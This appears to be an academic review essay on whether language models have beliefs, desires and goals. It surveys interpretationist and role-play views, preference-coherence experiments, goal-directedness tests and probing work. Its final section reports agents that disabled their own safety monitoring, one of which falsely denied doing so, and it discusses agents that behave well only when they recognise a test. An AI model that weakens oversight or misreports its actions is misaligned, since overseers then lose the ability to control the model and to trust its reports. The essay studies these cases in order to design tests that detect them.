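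Congdon objects that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about whoever is typing. But ELIZA worked by matching keywords and turning people's sentences into questions. Anyone who has read its short list of rules can predict its replies without mentioning desires, so the attribution is redundant, as it is for the thermostat. Nobody has a comparable list for a large language model, so attributing desires to one isn't redundant for the same reason.

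His other objection is harder to answer. If he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and he doubts that something so easily displaced is a psychological state. On the thread view, a single quasi-agent has changed its mind about nearly everything without learning anything, which is not how beliefs behave. If the quasi-beliefs belong to the persona instead, the instruction replaces one persona with another, and neither changes its mind. This description is neater, but it is useful only if we can recognise a persona independently of the beliefs we want to explain. The directions that researchers have found for the assistant and the evil character give some independent evidence, but there may be none for a villain that somebody has just invented.

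### Real attitudes or role-play

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do without the prefix. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", as quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). They start from what everyone can see, which is that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and they reject theories of mind and facts about how the network computes as starting points. They reason that answering a question requires knowing the answer, knowing requires believing, and acting requires intentions. In their view, ChatGPT's mistakes do not show that it has no mind, since people make plenty of mistakes too.

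Davidson thought the connections between attitudes made attribution harder, because an interpreter had to find a whole pattern before attributing any one belief, but Cappelen and Dever use them to make it easier, inferring the other attitudes from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. Their argument therefore depends on whether ChatGPT really does answer questions. A recorded announcement at a station seems to answer the question of when the next train leaves, and Block's machine seems to answer every question. Cappelen and Dever can deny that either really answers questions, but to explain why, they would probably have to mention how the responses are produced.

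Goldstein and Levinstein put more weight on the models' internal workings. They think the models probably have inner representations, and they reply to sceptics who say that the models only repeat what they have memorised or that words can't mean anything to a system without senses. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks the problem is that interpretationism makes it too easy to attribute mental states to artificial systems.

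In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and others propose that we can keep using words like "knows" and "thinks" for a chatbot as long as we remember that it is playing a part. On this view, a chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off is playing a frightened character, and we needn't suppose that anything behind the character is afraid. The system may still be unsafe, because if it can send emails and spend money, it may do what a frightened person would do.

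In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) accept that the chatbot is a character but argue that the character has a mind. They compare it with two friends, Roberta and Callum, who are playing Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and a long-winded bard. Callum can predict Roberta's next move equally well by asking what the queen wants or what Roberta wants, which includes keeping the game going. Asking what Roberta wants also works when she stops playing to make tea. Two minds explain everything that four would, so there is no reason to count the queen and the bard as further minds.

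Keeling and Street say that a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta. Several copies of a network, or several different networks, may produce one character's replies. Outside conversations, the networks tend to continue whatever text they are given, such as lines of data, and attributing beliefs and desires to them doesn't help predict the output. The character is therefore the only remaining candidate for having the beliefs and desires.

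They also explain why this doesn't apply to everything people talk to. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck is stranded on an island and befriends Wilson, a volleyball with a face painted on it. Suppose his brother joins him, and each separately predicts what Wilson will do based on what Wilson thinks. Their accounts of Wilson's mind have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could show either of them wrong. But two people who make different predictions about a chatbot, such as whether it will refuse a request, can test them and find out who was wrong.

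This is a good test for trivial content because it stops people from attributing whatever they like, but it does not show that the character is the right thing to attribute mental states to. Callum and a friend could also compare predictions about the queen and correct them as the game went on, yet Keeling and Street still say that the queen has no mind. They assume there is no player behind the chatbot, which could turn out to be false. Suppose that training had left a network with a tendency to seek high ratings from whoever was judging it, and that this tendency persisted whether the network was playing a tutor, a pirate or a villain. The tendency would then belong to the network, just as the wish to keep the game going belongs to Roberta and not to her character. Researchers could look for it by changing the character and seeing which habits stay the same.

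Critics often try to debunk the idea that language models have mental states. Alex Grzankowski and others examine two ways of doing so in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). One is to show that a model's impressive behaviour breaks down when the task changes slightly. The other is to explain the behaviour by its causes, for instance by saying that the model was only trained to predict the next word. They think both challenges are serious but neither is decisive, and that ordinary attributions of belief and desire can stand until somebody gives a specific reason to withdraw them. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

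If a model's supposed belief disappears when someone rewords the question, the attribution has failed a test that any good attribution should pass. Explaining a model's behavior by its training doesn't rule out a goal in the same way. Evolution explains why mice look for food, but mice still have the goal of finding it. Training would make the goal redundant as an explanation only if we could predict from the training alone what the model would do in a new situation, and we rarely can.

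### Preferences and how to test them

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in the pattern of a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models again and again which of two they would prefer. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would come out as indifferent. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the numbers to fit the answers as well as possible by the rule

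P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a difference into a probability, so that equal averages give one half.

A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the model chose between each pair by tossing a fair coin, its preferences among any three outcomes would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. In the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. The larger models also valued gambles at close to the average value of their prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60 per cent of the time.

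Consistency alone is weak evidence of a goal. A program that always picked whichever description came first in the alphabet would have no cycles in its preferences, but it would do badly on the gambles and on questions it had to answer in its own words. Those tests therefore matter more than the absence of cycles, but they still mostly measure a model's answers. A model trained on a lot of text about what people value might rank outcomes sensibly and never act on the ranking.

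Some of the rankings were alarming. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. The result is hard to interpret because the models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for rating the two as equally good. Converting a small but steady leaning into an exchange rate can make it look like a considered judgement.

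Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined the related practice of surveying models to find out which culture's values they share. They tested three assumptions: that the results are stable, that a model's answers on some issues predict its answers on others, and that prompts can reliably make it take a particular culture's point of view. They found serious problems with all three, and small changes in how the questions were presented could change the results. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong reversals in models from the Claude, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Kimi and Doubao families when the wording of a choice changed. DeepSeek's models were comparatively stable.

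An interpreter could still claim that these models are coherent and care about wording, much as one could defend the people who chose a certain million over a gamble. To rule out this defense, researchers have to decide which descriptions count as the same outcome before they see the answers. A reversal between those descriptions is then evidence against a settled preference for that outcome, but not against the model's other preferences. People's choices also shift with wording, and nobody takes this to show that they have no preferences at all.

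Studies from 2026 have moved towards testing models on real choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave models pairs of actual tasks and found, as Mazeika and colleagues had, that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. It criticises an earlier experiment for treating a model's answer about a hypothetical choice as a real choice. It also cites another study from the same year that found only moderate coherence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) broadly supports the view that models have stable, measurable preferences. In its most useful experiment, the researchers trained an open model further to have specific levels of risk tolerance, and its choices then matched those levels closely. This is better evidence than a good fit to old choices, because the researchers set the levels before the model made its choices.

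High coherence can still have a very simple cause. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested models on choices between short-term and long-term options. For periods of one to five years, where copying the nearest obvious case would give the wrong answer, large models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 made the rational choice 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Most small open models did so less than half the time. But the Claude models seemed to be following a rule of taking the short-term option for any period under ten years. Over longer periods, where the rule did not apply, some of the smaller Claude models chose by the order of the options. Across the models, the size of the reward had little effect on the choice.

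A system that wants a reward should usually care how big the reward is. If the ten-year rule predicts all of a model's choices, we gain nothing by adding that the model weighs the present against the future. A score of 100 per cent on the original choices could not have distinguished the two explanations. The experiment shows that we can test them by varying something that matters to the supposed goal but not to the simpler rule.

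### Stacking blocks and crossing grids

Goals that somebody gives a model are easier to study than goals it might have acquired in training. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which scores how fully a system uses its abilities, tested eight models in a simulated world of blocks in the spring of 2025. In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. For a 10-centimetre block, that is an error of about a centimetre, which averaging sixteen measurements would reduce to about a quarter of a centimetre.

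Every model took fewer measurements of block heights when it needed them to build something than when measuring a block was its only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. When the models were scored on how fully they used their abilities, their ranking was much the same from task to task, which suggests that the score measures something about the models themselves.

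Those models are old now, and their scores are a poor basis for judging current ones. A low score is still hard to interpret, because the researchers tested only the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model may stop measuring early because its goal of building a tall tower is weak or because its goal of finishing is strong. One could test this by providing more measurements without extra steps, for instance by supplying twenty at once, and checking whether the model uses them.

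Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigating small grids with walls. It chose a best move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model having only learned to go right and down.

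The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked the key up 17 per cent of the time, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in games, and the model had presumably learned this from its training text. Saying that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of what it does, but adding that it is drawn to keys predicts more. Testing only grids with a door would not have revealed this difference.

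### When an inner state is a belief

A model that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing a different goal, or it may represent the goal's location incorrectly. To distinguish these explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 75 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid.

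This is much better than inventing a false belief to excuse each mistake, because the belief comes independently from the probe. But chance could explain part of the 58 per cent. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many wrong moves look right. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real grids did, averaging about 83 per cent compared with 87 per cent. The maps did better than the real grids once the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but some of that improvement came from counting more moves as correct.

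Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions that an inner state should meet before we call it a belief.

- Accuracy: it should usually be right about matters on which the model has good information.
- Coherence: it should fit with the model's other beliefs, so that a model which represents a sentence as true represents its negation as false.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
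- Use: it should affect what the model says and does.

All four conditions are matters of degree. Accuracy alone is very easy to satisfy, since a tree's rings accurately record past rainfall. The rings also record it in the same way every year, but they fail the condition on use because the tree doesn't use the record. Use alone is also too weak, because damaging almost any part of a network changes its output.

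Tests of these conditions have had mixed results. Earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes which could tell true sentences from false ones often failed on negated sentences, so the representations they detected were not coherent enough to be beliefs. Work by Lampinen and others in 2026, which Beckmann and Butlin discuss, raises a new difficulty for uniformity. It found that a direction separating what a network treats as true from what it treats as false depends on the persona. The direction seems to show what the current character holds true, which makes it harder to use as evidence of what the network believes independently of its characters.

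Chalmers describes some of the best evidence that networks use their internal representations. Researchers trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activity. When they changed the activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. In another experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. A belief should affect other behaviour in roughly this way, but the edit had limited effects. When asked about towers in Rome, the edited model did not mention the Eiffel Tower.

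The evidence for maps in GPT-OSS-20B is weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, at the tokens that described the grid or just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the kind of token where their probes had found the maps had no effect. The model must use some information about the grid to choose a move, but they haven't shown that it uses the states that the probes read.

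Probes were more successful at detecting plans. After the model had reasoned about a grid, a small probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Using the model's activity before reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. A larger probe should have done better if the probes were solving the grids themselves, but it did not do so consistently.

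There is no comparable list of conditions for goals. Researchers train probes for beliefs on sentences they know to be true or false, but nobody has a set of goals that they know a model to have. Researchers found a feature in one of the Claude models that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this feature may represent a manner of speaking rather than the goal of pleasing people, since a person can be sycophantic without intending to be, or even having the concept. If OpenAI had found such a feature in GPT-4o, that would not have shown that the model "aimed to please".

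### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Whether an AI agent has a goal or only a habit became a practical question in October 2026. ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been trying too hard to do their jobs, which it called benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

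Describing the agents' behaviour as "over-persistence" attributes to them the goal of finishing their tasks, with the monitoring happening to be in the way. Their behaviour also fits the explanation that they wanted less monitoring and the instructions gave them an opportunity. The false denial does not clearly favour this second explanation. An agent that wants to avoid supervision has a reason to hide it, but an agent that only wants its work accepted also has a reason to hide a fault in that work, and a model may give a false account of what it did without any purpose.

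More examples of the same kind would not help much in distinguishing a goal of finishing the task from a goal of reducing monitoring. An agent that wants to finish its task will also want less monitoring whenever monitoring slows it down, so both goals then lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when somebody changes what the action achieves.

| Change to the situation | An agent that wants to finish the task | An agent that wants less monitoring |
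|---|---|---|
| Monitoring no longer slows the task | Leaves the monitoring alone | Weakens it when it gets the chance |
| The task goes better with monitoring on | Keeps it on | Weakens it, even at some cost to the task |
| Something else gets in the way, such as a limit on spending | Tries to get round that too | Has no special reason to |

The agents may also have misunderstood what their instructions allowed. To test this, OpenAI could state explicitly that the instructions do not cover monitoring. An agent that had misunderstood should then stop. If an agent carried on, that would suggest a bad goal rather than a false belief, but it wouldn't show which of the two goals the agent had.

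Suppose researchers run ten trials in which the monitoring makes no difference to the task, and the agent leaves it alone every time. Suppose also that an agent that wanted less monitoring would weaken it in half of such trials, while one that wanted to finish the task would do so by accident in 1 per cent. The result then has a probability of about 0.001 if the agent wants less monitoring and 0.90 if it wants to finish the task, so the trials favour the second hypothesis, over-persistence, by more than 900 to 1.

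Those odds assume that the agent doesn't know it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals might behave well in an evaluation because that serves its goals. If an agent that dislikes monitoring has a 30 per cent chance of recognising the trials and behaving well, the probability that it produces ten good results rises from 0.001 to about 0.30. The odds in favour of over-persistence then fall to 3 to 1, and a thousand more good results would hardly raise them. A bad result would be much more informative, because an agent that only wanted to finish its task would have no reason to produce one.

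Reading the agent's written reasoning is a poor alternative, since experiments have shown that such reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer. It is especially unreliable when the agent has already given one false account. A better source would be the "thought log" that Chalmers would like researchers to build, a running list of everything a system currently believes and aims at, but he expects this to take decades.

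Researchers could look for an internal state that is active when an agent weakens its monitoring, and copy it into the same agent while it does an unrelated task. If the state represents an obstacle, the agent should start working around whatever obstacles it meets in the new task. If it represents being watched, the agent should turn its attention to the monitoring, even when that doesn't help with the task. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with the agent playing other characters. If the effect appears only with the usual assistant character, changing that character might remove it. If it appears with every character, the goal belongs to the network, and a new character would have it too.
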